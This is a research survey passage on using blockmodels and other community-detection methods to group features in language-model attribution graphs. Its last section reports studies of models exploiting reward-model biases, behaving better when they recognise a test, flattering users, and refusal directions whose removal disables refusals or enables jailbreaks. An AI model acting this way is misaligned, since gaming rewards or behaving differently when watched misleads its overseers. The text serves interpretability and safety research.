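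An earlier paper, Peixoto (2012), *Parsimonious module inference in large networks*, explains why. For a network with N nodes, E edges and B perfectly separated groups of equal size, the change in description length compared with a single group is

E h(x) − (E − N) log B

with x = B(B + 1) / 2E and h(x) = (1 + x) log(1 + x) − x log x. The second term is the saving. Knowing the groups makes each edge cheaper to describe by log B, because an edge that starts in one clique's group must end there too, while listing each node's group costs log B per node. The first term is the cost of stating the group-to-group table, which has B(B + 1)/2 entries in an undirected network. For the 64 cliques, N is 640 and E is 2,880. With logarithms to base 2, the formula gives these figures in bits:

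| Number of groups | Saving on edges, minus the cost of listing groups | Cost of the table | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8,960 | 800 | 8,160 |
| 32 | 11,200 | 2,120 | 9,080 |
| 64 | 13,440 | 4,866 | 8,574 |

Going from 32 groups to 64 saves another 2,240 bits on the edges but adds 2,746 bits to the table, so the model stops at 32. Finding the value of B with the largest net saving gives a maximum number of groups of

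B_max ≈ μ √E

where μ depends only on the average degree. If the average degree stays fixed as the network grows, E grows in proportion to N, so the maximum grows as √N.

The result depends on a flat prior, which treats every possible table as equally likely before seeing the data. Under this prior, the table takes many bits to describe even when it is very regular, as it is here, with edges only on the diagonal. The formula also assumes that edges are sparse. Peixoto notes that the formula overstates the information in densely connected groups such as cliques, and that an exact calculation would resolve smaller groups.

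### How large is the limit in an attribution graph?

The pruned graphs that Patel and colleagues compared with human annotations had about 585 features. The square root of 585 is about 24, which suggests that a flat SBM would find at most 24 groups, with an average of at least 24 features each. Human annotators' supernodes averaged about five features, and 585 features would make 117 groups of that size. On this rough comparison, a flat SBM would merge most families that small.

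However, √N gives only a sense of scale, because the real limit depends on the number of edges. In a directed network the table has B² entries, and Peixoto's formula then gives the following limits for 585 features:

| Outgoing edges per feature | Maximum number of groups | Average group size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 33 |
| 10 | 43 | 14 |
| 30 | 80 | 7 |

So a lightly pruned graph could support much smaller groups than a heavily pruned one of the same size. Edge weights may help further, since two families can differ in the strength of their ties even when they connect to the same groups. But the formula assumes perfectly separated groups, and real families will overlap.

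The limit also applies to the number of groups, not directly to the size of each one, so a family of five can remain separate among larger groups if its edges are distinctive enough. With 20 groups already in the model, one more adds 41 entries to a directed table. If the graph has 5,850 edges, those entries take about 160 bits to encode. A small family with many unusual edges may save that many bits, but one with only a few edges probably won't.

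The figure of five features may be too low. When the language model used by Patel and colleagues grouped only the 50 most influential features of each graph, it produced 7.1 groups on average, with about 4 features each. When it grouped features from the whole graph, the number of groups rose only to 8.3, but their average size rose to 26. Most of the extra features joined existing groups. People who annotate by hand may stop after finding a family's most influential members. If so, some families are large enough for a flat SBM to find, although the larger groups could also be less precise.

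### When the edges contain too little information

The resolution limit comes from the way a method scores partitions, so a better score can remove it. A different problem arises when the edges barely differ from random ones. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, used methods from statistical physics to find where this happens. Suppose an SBM generates a large network with q equal groups and an average degree of c. The probability of an edge is c_in / N within a group and c_out / N between groups. The groups are easy to detect only if

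|c_in − c_out| > q √c

With four groups and an average degree of 16, the difference must be more than 16, so a node needs on average more than 7 of its 16 edges inside its own group. Chance alone would give 4. If the average were 6, the groups would be real, but the network would look essentially the same as a random one. The threshold of 5.4 out of 8 edges in Newman and Clauset's tests comes from the same formula with two groups.

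With many groups, recovery below this threshold can be possible, although people often describe the threshold as a point below which no method can work. *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (Chin, Mossel and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that recovery below the threshold is impossible with two groups but can be possible in principle with five or more. Even with five or more, it probably can't be done in a reasonable amount of computing time. However, the paper proves that when the number of groups is well above √N, an efficient algorithm can find some of the structure below the threshold. *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities* (Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) provides evidence for a new, lower threshold in that case, including for denser networks.

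A graph of 585 features with 117 families would have more than √N groups, so the newer results are the relevant ones. They hold for very large networks and leave constants unspecified, so they don't give a number for an attribution graph. All of these results also assume that an SBM generated the network, which is at best roughly true of an attribution graph. In practice, finding a weakly connected family may require more information, such as extra prompts, lighter pruning or labels on some features. Changing the score won't help if the edges don't distinguish the family.

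Choosing the partition with the shortest description length can also miss groups that are still partly detectable. In one of Peixoto's tests with ten planted groups, the shortest description had only one group once the average degree fell below about 6, but fitting the model with the number of groups fixed at ten still recovered some of the true partition. Finding no groups in a sparse graph is therefore weak evidence that no families exist.

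### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest change to modularity is to multiply the expected number of edges by a resolution parameter, γ. In the ring of 30 cliques, a γ slightly above 1.36 keeps the cliques separate because it raises the expected number of edges between neighbors from 0.73 to more than the one edge they share. But a higher γ makes large groups more likely to split, since their halves may share fewer edges than this higher expected number. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) found that when group sizes vary widely, no single γ prevents both merging and splitting, even for groups that other methods find easily.

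*Community detection in networks* gives a formula for the best γ, but the formula assumes that all groups have similar rates of internal and external edges. Feature graphs are unlikely to meet this condition, because they may contain both a large group of features for common words and a family of only five features.

Edge weights can help if edges between families are weaker than those inside them, as *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) proposes. Halving the weight of the edges between cliques in the ring raises the limit from 22 cliques to 42 but doesn't remove it. In an attribution graph, however, the strongest edges may well run between families.

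For roles, the nested SBM is a better option. *Hierarchical block structures and high-resolution model selection in large networks* (Peixoto, 2013) treats the group-to-group table as a small network, fits another SBM to it, and repeats this until only one group is left. If many groups of city features feed many groups of state features, the upper level can describe that pattern once, so the detailed table takes fewer bits to describe. The maximum number of groups then grows roughly as N / log N instead of √N. For 585 nodes, N / log N is about 92 with natural logarithms, but this is only a growth rate, so the true maximum could be higher or lower. On the 64 cliques, the nested model put each clique in its own group and had a shorter description than the flat one.

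The nested model includes the flat one as a special case, and the program chooses the number of levels from the data. It also works with Peixoto's weighted SBM, so it can use signed edges. But its advantage depends on some pattern among the groups. *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014) shows this for a related method that groups nodes by the movement of a random walker. The hierarchical version of that method resolves small groups only if they are nested inside clear larger ones. Attribution graphs may have this structure, for example if families for particular kinds of harm all feed the same refusal families, but nobody appears to have tested this.

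Zhang and Peixoto (2020), in *Statistical inference of assortative community structures*, avoid the limit in another way, by using a simpler model that can find any number of communities if the evidence is strong enough. Because it finds only communities, it is unsuitable for families without internal edges.

A researcher could also cluster only the relevant part of the graph. At the √N limit the average group has √N members, so reducing a graph from 585 features to 60 lowers the average group size from about 24 to 8. But the researcher then has to decide which features are relevant before finding the families. Removing the other features can also make two roles look the same, just as deleting the token nodes merged all four features in the toy graph. A reasonable compromise is to put the other features in a few fixed groups, so that ties to them still count but add only a few rows and columns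 to the table.

Searching again inside each group, as Fortunato and Barthélemy did, has a similar drawback because it ignores edges to other groups. A second search for roles should therefore keep those edges.

### Rare families and feature splitting

A rare family that matters for safety is especially likely to disappear. Suppose five features respond to signs that the model is being tested and are active on only 5 of 100 prompts. Averaging over all the prompts would weaken their edges at least twentyfold. The other 95 prompts also add features and groups unrelated to testing. In a flat directed SBM, adding a group requires 41 new table entries if the model already has 20 groups and 201 if it has 100. Collecting more ordinary prompts can therefore make the rare family harder to find.

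The loss is also easy to overlook because the five features would still appear in the results, perhaps grouped with features for school exams and software tests. Steering that group would change all of these features at once, and a small effect on the model's behaviour during tests could go unnoticed. Using more prompts that activate the family and fitting them separately from the general sample would reduce this risk.

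Feature splitting works in the opposite direction. When researchers train a larger transcoder, it often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. One refusal feature might become separate features for refusing requests about weapons, drugs and malware. If these still connect to the same groups, the family gains members but keeps the same role. Suppose every feature in the 585-node graph splits into four. A family of five grows to 20, while √N only doubles, from about 24 to 48. The family is still below the average size at the limit, but it has gone from about a fifth of that size to about two fifths.

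The benefit may be smaller in practice. The narrower features tend to be active on different prompts, so a single graph might contain only one or two of them. Rare concepts may also split less than common ones, because a transcoder reduces its total error most by representing common text well. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting among their pieces of model weights, so families of these pieces may be smaller and more likely to be merged.

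Because edge density, weights and splitting all affect the limit, a researcher would do better to measure it than to rely on √N. One way is to add an artificial family to the real graph and see whether the method returns it as a separate group. The artificial family should have as many features and edges as the rare family might have. Repeating the test with larger families and stronger edges would show how small a family the method can find in that graph.

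## How should the number of groups be chosen?

Keeping small families separate takes a fairly large number of groups, but a researcher can't use a blockmodel's fit alone to decide when to stop adding them. Splitting a group never lowers the best possible likelihood, because both halves can keep the old group's tie probabilities. Putting every node in its own group gives a perfect fit, as in the toy graph, but that partition is no simpler than the network itself. Any rule for choosing the number of groups must therefore balance fit against something else.

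### Counting the bits

Suppose ten features can feed 20 features in a later layer. Five are Texas features and five are "say a capital" features, and the 20 targets are already in two groups of ten, one for each subject. The five Texas features have edges to 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 of the Texas targets and to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the capital targets, respectively. For the "say a capital" features, the counts for the two target groups are swapped.

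For an SBM, the description length in bits is

D = −log₂ P(network | partition) − log₂ P(partition)

The first term is the cost of listing the edges for someone who already knows the groups, and the second is the cost of stating the groups. If every tie probability is equally likely in advance, a block with n(r, s) possible edges, of which m(r, s) exist, costs

log₂ [n(r, s) + 1] + log₂ C(n(r, s), m(r, s))

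where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. The first part states how many edges exist, and the second states which ones. A standard way to state a partition of N nodes into B groups costs

log₂ N + log₂ C(N − 1, B − 1) + log₂ [N! / (n(1)! n(2)! … n(B)!)]

for the number of groups, their sizes n(r) and their members. Here are the results for four ways of grouping the ten features, in bits:

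| Grouping | Edges at best-fitting probabilities | Edges, including the cost of the probabilities | Groups | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 200.0 | 206.0 | 3.3 | 209.3 |
| Two families | 144.4 | 155.7 | 14.5 | 170.2 |
| Each family split in two | 128.7 | 149.8 | 24.3 | 174.1 |
| Every feature alone | 121.7 | 162.9 | 25.1 | 188.0 |

(The third row separates the two features in each family with the clearest preference from the other three.)

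The first column keeps falling as the groups get smaller, which is the original problem. The description length is lowest for the two families.

Description length also has a Bayesian meaning, which Peixoto's methods use. A partition's probability given the network is proportional to 2 to the power of −D, so the partition with the shortest description is the most probable. A difference of 3.9 bits makes the partition into two families about 15 times as probable as the four-group partition in the table. However, there are many other four-group partitions, and together they could have a substantial share of the probability.

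### When the criteria disagree

Integrated likelihood criteria average the likelihood over all possible tie probabilities instead of using the best-fitting ones. The second column of the table gives one such average in bits. Using it alone, we would choose four groups, but adding the bits needed to specify the groups changes the choice to two.

De Nicola and colleagues describe the SBM as a mixture model, in which each node belongs to group r with some probability π(r). The most common integrated criterion for this model is the integrated classification likelihood (ICL). For a directed network, it is approximately

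ICL = log L + Σ n(r) log π(r) − ½ B² log [N(N − 1)] − ½ (B − 1) log N

where log L is the best log-likelihood of the edges for the chosen partition. The researcher calculates the ICL for several values of B and picks the highest. In a graph of 585 features, going from 20 groups to 21 adds a penalty of about 380 bits. For the same step in a graph with 5,850 edges, a flat SBM with Peixoto's prior needs only about 160 bits for the larger table. ICL could therefore return noticeably fewer groups. Its approximation works best when every block contains plenty of data, and many blocks in a sparse attribution graph are nearly empty.

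A third approach is to hide some of the edges and non-edges, fit the model to the rest, and add up the log-probabilities it assigns to the hidden ones. The best number of groups is the one with the highest total. Very small groups can score badly. If a feature in its own group has edges to all nine of its visible targets, its fitted probability is 1, and a single hidden non-edge makes the total minus infinity. Estimating the probability as (m + 1) / (n + 2), where m is the number of edges among n visible pairs, avoids this and gives 10/11 here.

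Prediction has no separate penalty for extra groups, so it can favour a split that improves the forecasts only slightly and that a description-length criterion would not justify. It can also fail to distinguish between models. Herlau and colleagues found that versions with and without degree correction predicted hidden edges about equally well. In an attribution graph, hidden edges are too easy to predict because the visible edges of the same feature depend on the same activation and decoder. A stricter test would be to fit the groups and their table on some prompts, then predict the edges between the same features on others.

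No criterion will be best for every network. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018), which compares 16 methods, cites a theorem that any community detection method that performs better on some networks must perform worse on others.

### How current work chooses

Arora and colleagues set ADAG's number of groups by hand, using 64 for state capitals and 20 for a set of prompts about medical advice. On the capitals questions, the silhouette score was higher with 64 groups than with 16 for seven of the nine clustering methods they compared, and lower for the other two. Two group counts are too few to show where the score would peak. Even a clear peak might not give the right number, because many tiny groups of near-duplicate features could score well while splitting every family.

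Stability could also guide the choice. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025) proposes using it for models that make predictions from tables of data. In that paper, a feature is a column of the table, such as income, and an edge joins two features that tend to influence the same predictions. The researcher repeatedly resamples the data, finds communities each time, and chooses the graph settings that give the most similar partitions. Stability isn't enough on its own, since a partition with everything in one group never changes, so Moradi also requires a minimum modularity or a description-length target. The same procedure could work for attribution graphs by resampling prompts.

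### Description length for pieces of a model's weights

Bushnaq and colleagues use description length to cluster their pieces of a model's weights, so that one group can combine pieces from several weight matrices. For a partition into k groups, they minimise

L = Σ s(i) [log₂ k + α r(i)]

where s(i) is the number of tokens on which at least one piece in group i matters, and r(i) is the number of pieces in the group. The term log₂ k is the cost of naming one of k groups each time it matters. The term α r(i) represents the work of examining every piece in the group to understand a single token. Merging groups makes naming cheaper, but it also means examining pieces that did nothing on that token.

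Suppose there are 10,000 groups, α is 10, and two single pieces each matter on 100 tokens. Kept separate, the pieces add about 4,660 to the total. If they share 80 tokens, a merged group matters on 120 tokens and adds about 3,990, so merging is worthwhile. If they share only 20, the merged group matters on 180 tokens and adds about 5,990, so it is better to keep them separate.

The program starts with every piece in its own group and ranks all possible mergers by their effect on L. It picks one at random, strongly favouring those that give the lowest L, so that it is less likely to get stuck with a poor early choice. It has about a 63 per cent chance of picking one of the five best-ranked mergers. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further mergers began to increase L.

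This procedure finds the number of groups automatically, but only after the researcher has chosen α. For two single pieces that matter equally often, merging lowers L if

α < [co / (1 − co)] × ½ log₂ k

where co is the share of one piece's tokens on which the other also matters. With 10,000 groups and α = 1, an overlap of 13 per cent is enough. With α = 10, the overlap has to be at least 60 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues offer this inequality as a guide to choosing α, but they have no rule that fixes its value.

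The inequality also leaves out a small effect that matters for rare pieces. Each merger reduces k by one, so naming any group takes slightly less information. If α is 10, this reduction is enough to merge two equally rare pieces that never matter together, as long as each matters on fewer than about 7 per cent as many tokens as the average group. Rare mechanisms could therefore end up in the same group just because they are rare.

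Unlike an SBM's description length, L ignores how the pieces are connected. It also leaves out the bits needed to state the groups, because these are counted only once and become negligible with enough text. So a good result for these pieces wouldn't show that the same approach works for ties between features.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clusters, because single pieces were usually interpretable without them. Clustering also did little to make the results more repeatable. When they compared models decomposed with different random seeds, the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.28 for single pieces and 0.32 for clustered components, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. They suspect that there may be no single correct set of mechanisms, because many sets may describe the model equally well.

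### Many partitions can score almost equally well

Choosing the number of groups doesn't settle which nodes belong in each one. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that this can be a serious problem for modularity. If a network consists of k similar groups with few edges between them, merging two groups lowers modularity by at most about 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. Because the loss is so small, many combinations of the groups score almost as well as the best one. A connected network of 20 groups has more than 500,000 such combinations.

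These partitions can differ in important ways. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring partitions of a bacterium's metabolic network, which has 482 nodes and is therefore similar in size to a pruned attribution graph. They measured the distance between two partitions, C and C′, by the variation of information,

VI = H(C | C′) + H(C′ | C)

where H(C | C′) is the information needed to state C once C′ is known. To check whether the partitions disagreed only about small groups, they kept the nine largest groups in each partition and merged all the others. The average distance fell by just 0.05 per cent. Almost half of the original distance remained when they kept only the two largest groups. Good and colleagues warn that likelihoods can have many near-equal solutions too, and recommend sampling partitions instead of relying on one.

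A common way to report agreement between two partitions is the adjusted Rand index,

ARI = (a − e) / (M − e)

where a is the number of node pairs that both partitions put together, e is the number expected by chance for groups of the same sizes, and M is the average number of pairs that each partition puts together. Identical partitions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

A grouping can get a high adjusted Rand index even if it merges two small groups that should be separate. Arora and colleagues sorted neurons by hand into six groups, which put 41 of the 253 pairs of neurons together. If an algorithm returned the same groups but merged the "Dallas" and "Texas" neurons, with two in each, it would put 45 pairs together, and the index would still be 0.94.

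A family can also stay together while the rest of the partition changes. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) linked attention heads in GPT-2 small when the weights of one head write in directions that another reads. Wang then ran Louvain, a fast method for finding partitions with high modularity, with ten random seeds. Nine runs gave five communities and one gave six. The adjusted Rand index between the first run and each of the others averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67. The model's five main induction heads, which help it copy earlier text, were in the same community in every run.

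Wang tested the community of 30 heads from the first run by fixing each head's signal at its average value. This removed 94.7 per cent of the model's gain from seeing repeated text, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets of heads with the same number in each layer. Fixing the five induction heads alone removed 60.8 per cent. The community therefore contains other heads that matter for copying, but the test does not show whether five communities are better than six.

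The ten runs probably understate the uncertainty because they vary only the search and keep the edges and the resolution parameter fixed. Good and colleagues also found that Louvain partitions of the metabolic network were more alike than those from a slower, more varied search. The standard deviation of the average group density was 0.095 for Louvain and 0.223 for the slower search. A small number of communities doesn't guarantee useful groups either. In Pythia-2.8B, a larger model, the community with most of the main induction heads contained 443 of its 1,024 heads.

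For feature families, it would help to report the stability of each family as well as the distribution of the number of groups and the agreement between whole partitions. For example, if the five features of a family share a group with each other in about 90 per cent of sampled partitions, and with any other feature in fewer than 20 per cent, the family is stable even if the total number of groups isn't. The samples should vary the prompts and pruning thresholds as well as the random seed.

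### What does a probability mean for a computed edge?

Attribution edges are calculated, so a single graph has no sampling noise for an SBM to separate from the real structure. The SBM's assumption of independent edges also fails, so the usual criteria are likely to return too many groups. Suppose moving five features to a new group improves the fit by 1 bit on each of their 200 edges. If the edges were independent, the total gain would be 200 bits, more than the 160 bits needed to add a twenty-first group. But if the five features have similar decoders, their edges mostly repeat the same information. If the 200 edges contain only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, the real gain is 20 bits, which is too small to justify the split.

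A researcher could test for this by building graphs from random encoders and decoders with no planted families, using the same edge calculation and pruning as for the real graph. If the blockmodel finds ten groups in these graphs, finding ten in the real graph is weak evidence of families.

The choice of random comparison can make a large difference, as Wang found when deciding which heads to link in GPT-2 small. On average, 47 per cent of head pairs were more strongly connected than randomly oriented weights would be, and this comparison would have linked them all. Wang instead compared each connection with others of the same type and the same distance between layers, which left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. This test identifies connections that are unusual within the model, without treating the weights as a random sample.

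Description length can be defended in a similar way, because compression doesn't require the data to be random. In the example with ten features, listing all 200 possible edges as present or absent takes 200 bits, while the description with two families takes about 170. The second description is shorter whatever process produced the edges. But the number of bits saved depends on the method of description, and a method that took account of similar decoders might give a still shorter description with fewer groups. Compression therefore shows that the groups are a useful summary, but not that the model contains exactly two mechanisms.

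### Description or inference?

Network scientists disagree about how much to conclude from the results of a grouping method. Descriptive methods such as modularity look for a partition with a high score. Inferential methods such as the SBM estimate which partitions could plausibly have produced the network. Supporters of inference, including Peixoto, argue that people often use descriptive methods to draw conclusions that need statistical evidence. Modularity can find high-scoring groups even in a random network, so a high score alone doesn't show that the groups are real.

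Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Different approaches to community detection* that people look for communities for different reasons, and that the problem should determine the method. *Community detection in networks* calls the task ill-defined, with no agreed definition of a community and no standard way to validate one.

Choosing the number of groups by hand is reasonable for a diagram of one attribution graph. The researcher wants a readable summary, and 20 groups may be more useful than 64 even if 64 give a shorter description. It would still help to show which groups remain at other settings. A nested SBM makes this easier by giving groups at several levels.

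A claim about how many families of features a model has needs stronger evidence. The case for statistical inference is convincing here, but fitting a stochastic blockmodel (SBM) to one computed graph doesn't provide the necessary repeated observations. New prompts and retrained transcoders do provide variation, so a researcher could change both and check whether the same families appear again.

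## Can refusal, sycophancy and situational-awareness features be recovered as families?

When researchers repeat a grouping on new questions about capitals, they know roughly which families should reappear, such as features for the state and features for saying a capital. They have no such list for refusal, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy) or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it). As of December 2026, nobody appears to have fitted a blockmodel to an attribution graph, so no blockmodel has recovered a family for any of these behaviours. Researchers have still found features or directions that affect each of them, mostly by starting from the behaviour and working backwards.

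### How harmful topics lead to refusals

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. They started from the word "I", because the model usually opens a refusal with "I apologize". To look beyond this prompt, they followed the transcoder weights, corrected for joint activity, into and out of a feature for harmful requests in general. This feature received input from features for particular kinds of harm and fed into refusal features deeper in the model.

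They then made attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they were strongly connected to one another. This is probably the closest published result to a refusal family identified by its connections. However, averaging favours features that matter on every prompt over features that matter a lot on only a few. Features with strong mutual connections form a community, but they don't necessarily have the same role. When the researchers compared the features' decoders, they found several weak clusters with different meanings.

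The same analysis suggests at least two families. Features in one respond to dangerous subjects, such as backdoors in software, mostly in ordinary text. They feed features in another family, which respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically in conversations between a user and an assistant. Transcoders trained without such conversations had very few refusal features, so the family a researcher finds depends partly on the transcoder's training text.

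*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* describes a more automatic search, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, for features whose removal makes the model comply. The search collects sparse autoencoder features close to a refusal direction, prunes them to a minimal set, and then uses a statistical model of interactions to look for related features. But a minimal set can leave out real members of a family. If refusal depends on the combined effect of three features, removing any one may be enough, and the minimal set then contains only one.

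### What would a single refusal direction imply?

The direction in that search comes from an influential result of 2024. A direction is a pattern across a model's activations, written as a list of numbers r with length 1. To remove it from a list of activations h, researchers compute

h′ = h − (r · h) r

so that nothing in the result points along r. Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it made models refuse harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes this result as the basis for many later attacks and defences.

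Suppose refusal features read nothing but this direction. If we ignore what attention does along the way, the edge from a harm feature s to a refusal feature t is then

A(s → t) = a(s) u(s) v(t)

where a(s) is the harm feature's activation, u(s) is how far its decoder points along r, and v(t) is how strongly the refusal feature reads r. If three harm features have values of 2, 1 and 0.5 for a(s)u(s), and two refusal features have values of 1 and 3 for v(t), the edges are 2 and 6, 1 and 3, and 0.5 and 1.5. Each harm feature's edges are proportional to those of the others, so every pair has a cosine similarity of 1.

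A degree-corrected blockmodel has the same form, with one number for each source, one for each target and one for each pair of groups. It could therefore fit all these edges with one group of harm features and one group of refusal features. Any finer division, such as separating weapons features from fraud features, would have to come from other edges. A blockmodel would also add little to a ranking by u(s) for finding the features that drive refusal.

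*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of perpendicular directions whose positive combinations all control refusal. These sets, called cones, had up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Many directions can therefore control refusal, but a direction found by optimisation isn't necessarily one that the model uses on ordinary prompts.

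*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for 11 categories of refusal. Typical cosine similarities were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Steering along the different directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. The paper's explanation, based on sparse autoencoder features, is that the categories share a core of refusal features and each adds its own features that affect the style of the refusal. This pattern is more promising for finding families, because the core features and the category-specific ones should have different ties.

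But more dimensions don't guarantee clear groups. Suppose refusal features read two perpendicular directions equally well. The similarity between two harm features' outgoing ties is then the cosine of the angle between their outputs. If four harm features lie at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, each neighbouring pair has a similarity of 0.87, while the first and last have a similarity of 0. A partition that separates the first from the last has no natural place to divide the four, because they are equally spaced.

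*Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, the model still represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse. On ordinary prompts, the two signals mostly rise and fall together. Including some successful jailbreaks among the prompts would therefore help separate the corresponding families.

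### Groups behind harmful medical advice

Arora and colleagues tried ADAG, their automatic grouping method, on a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give dangerous advice about medication. Other researchers had found the prompt and tested 150 variants, whose rates of harmful answers ranged from 0 to 88.5 per cent.

ADAG sorted the neurons from all these variants into 20 groups. On the original prompt, Arora and colleagues then removed each group or doubled its activation, and sampled 50 replies each time. A language model judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it was coherent. Without steering, 28 per cent of the replies were harmful. The paper reports the results for five groups:

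| Group | Correlation with harm | Harmful if removed | Harmful if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pills safety redirect" | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| A group triggered by one word of the prompt | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| "Urgent medication reminders" | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| "Medication safety deflection" | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| "Unsafe pill advice framing" | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

(The correlation is between a group's attribution on each variant and the rate of harmful answers to that variant.)

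Two groups behaved as expected. The "pills safety redirect" group seems to protect against harmful answers, and removing it tripled the rate of harmful answers. The group triggered by one word had more influence on variants with more harmful answers, and changing its activation shifted the rate in the direction this correlation suggests.

When the "medication safety deflection" group was removed, the rate of harmful replies fell from 28 per cent to zero. Both the group's label and its correlation suggest that it protects against harmful answers, so removing it should have raised the rate. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" should have lowered the rate but doubled it. With 50 replies, each percentage has a standard error of up to seven points, so a rise from 28 to 38 per cent could be chance, but a fall from 28 to 0 is far too large to be.

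A coherent label is therefore weak evidence of what a group does. This may be because ADAG's profiles cover only the likely first tokens of the reply, whereas the judge read the whole reply. The paper labels one group "urgent medication reminders" in one place and "medical pronouns" in another, and suggests that it mainly helps the model follow instructions. Removing this group left all the replies coherent, so the absence of harmful advice wasn't due to garbled text.

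The table also lacks matched random groups of neurons. Changes in wording alone moved the rate of harmful answers from 0 to 88.5 per cent, so this behaviour is easy to disturb. Removing 23 or 51 other influential neurons might have had a large effect too.

### Sycophancy is several behaviours

Researchers first have to decide what a family of sycophancy features is supposed to do. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. Agreement is sycophantic if the model repeats a user's incorrect claim though it would otherwise have answered differently. In one example, the model would normally answer 6, but the user says 5 and the model agrees. If it also calls the user fantastic, the reply also counts as sycophantic praise.

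A grouping method could easily confuse features that work out the answer with features that copy the user's answer, because both raise the score of the same token when the user is right. They raise different tokens when the user is wrong, so a search for sycophancy features needs to include each question with a right claim, a wrong claim and no claim from the user.

Other researchers divide sycophancy further:

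- *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise for the person, for the process and for the outcome, and finds that most sycophantic praise is about the outcome. It also cites work in which experts largely agreed that unwarranted praise is sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours.
- *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) started from nine possible facets, including deference to authority, hedging and excitement.
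- *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) divides agreement by its cause. Two models can have the same sycophancy score although one seeks approval and the other avoids conflict, and the same remedy may not work for both.

Refusal, sycophancy and situational awareness are categories of behaviour, and each could involve several families of features or share a family with another category. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes that different forms of sycophancy are combinations of directions for personality traits. For example, low fairness would turn agreement into strategic flattery. If this is right, the same features would contribute to several forms of sycophancy, and a mixed-membership model would fit better than a partition, which has to put each feature in a single group.

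Attribution graphs have so far shown the results of agreeing with a user more clearly than the cause. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it couldn't do, along with an answer the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to an intermediate step that would produce it. Because the method froze attention, the graph didn't show why the model attended to the user's answer. The researchers suggest that sycophancy features might be involved, but if these act only through attention, the graph may leave them out.

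The same paper gives a more encouraging example of a related tendency. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the conversation format. After they found several related features and suppressed them together, the model added an unrequested verse to a poem about 12 per cent of the time, down from 48 per cent. In an answer about law schools, it advised calling the emergency services 6 per cent of the time, down from 42, and it stopped advising people to vote, which it had done 56 per cent of the time.

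These features nearly form a family, because they have a similar role in quite different responses. However, the researchers assembled the group by hand. Grouping features by joint activity might not have revealed it, since most of these features are active in nearly every conversation, as are features for the conversation format itself. Their outgoing edges would be more informative. The features don't explain everything the model does to please a reward model. It was also biased towards adding chocolate to recipes, and that response depended more on other pathways.

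Features that reduce sycophancy may also matter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, during training several features for factual explanation became more active on a sycophancy test, while the model became less sycophantic. A search limited to flattering replies could miss these features.

### Features for recognising a test

Research on situational awareness in this area has focused on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety tests make them look safer than they are.

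Anthropic compared an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final one, using a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer. On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the features whose activation rose most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. Anthropic then used other methods to collect six more features, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", and derived four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts.

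On 100 test prompts, the final model said more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the 14 features and directions made it mention testing less often. Inhibiting some of them also led to misconduct, on at most 8 or 9 per cent of the prompts, while inhibiting others caused none. Inhibiting ten random features of the same strength reduced the mentions by less and never caused misconduct.

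So features with very different labels can have similar effects. But whether they form one family depends on which effect we consider, because all of them influence whether the model mentions a test, but only some influence whether it misbehaves. They also explain little of the model's natural behaviour. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version, the four features that had grown more active only weakly predicted which would be misaligned. These experiments don't group the features by their connections, and Anthropic suggests using circuit-finding methods to investigate the mechanism.

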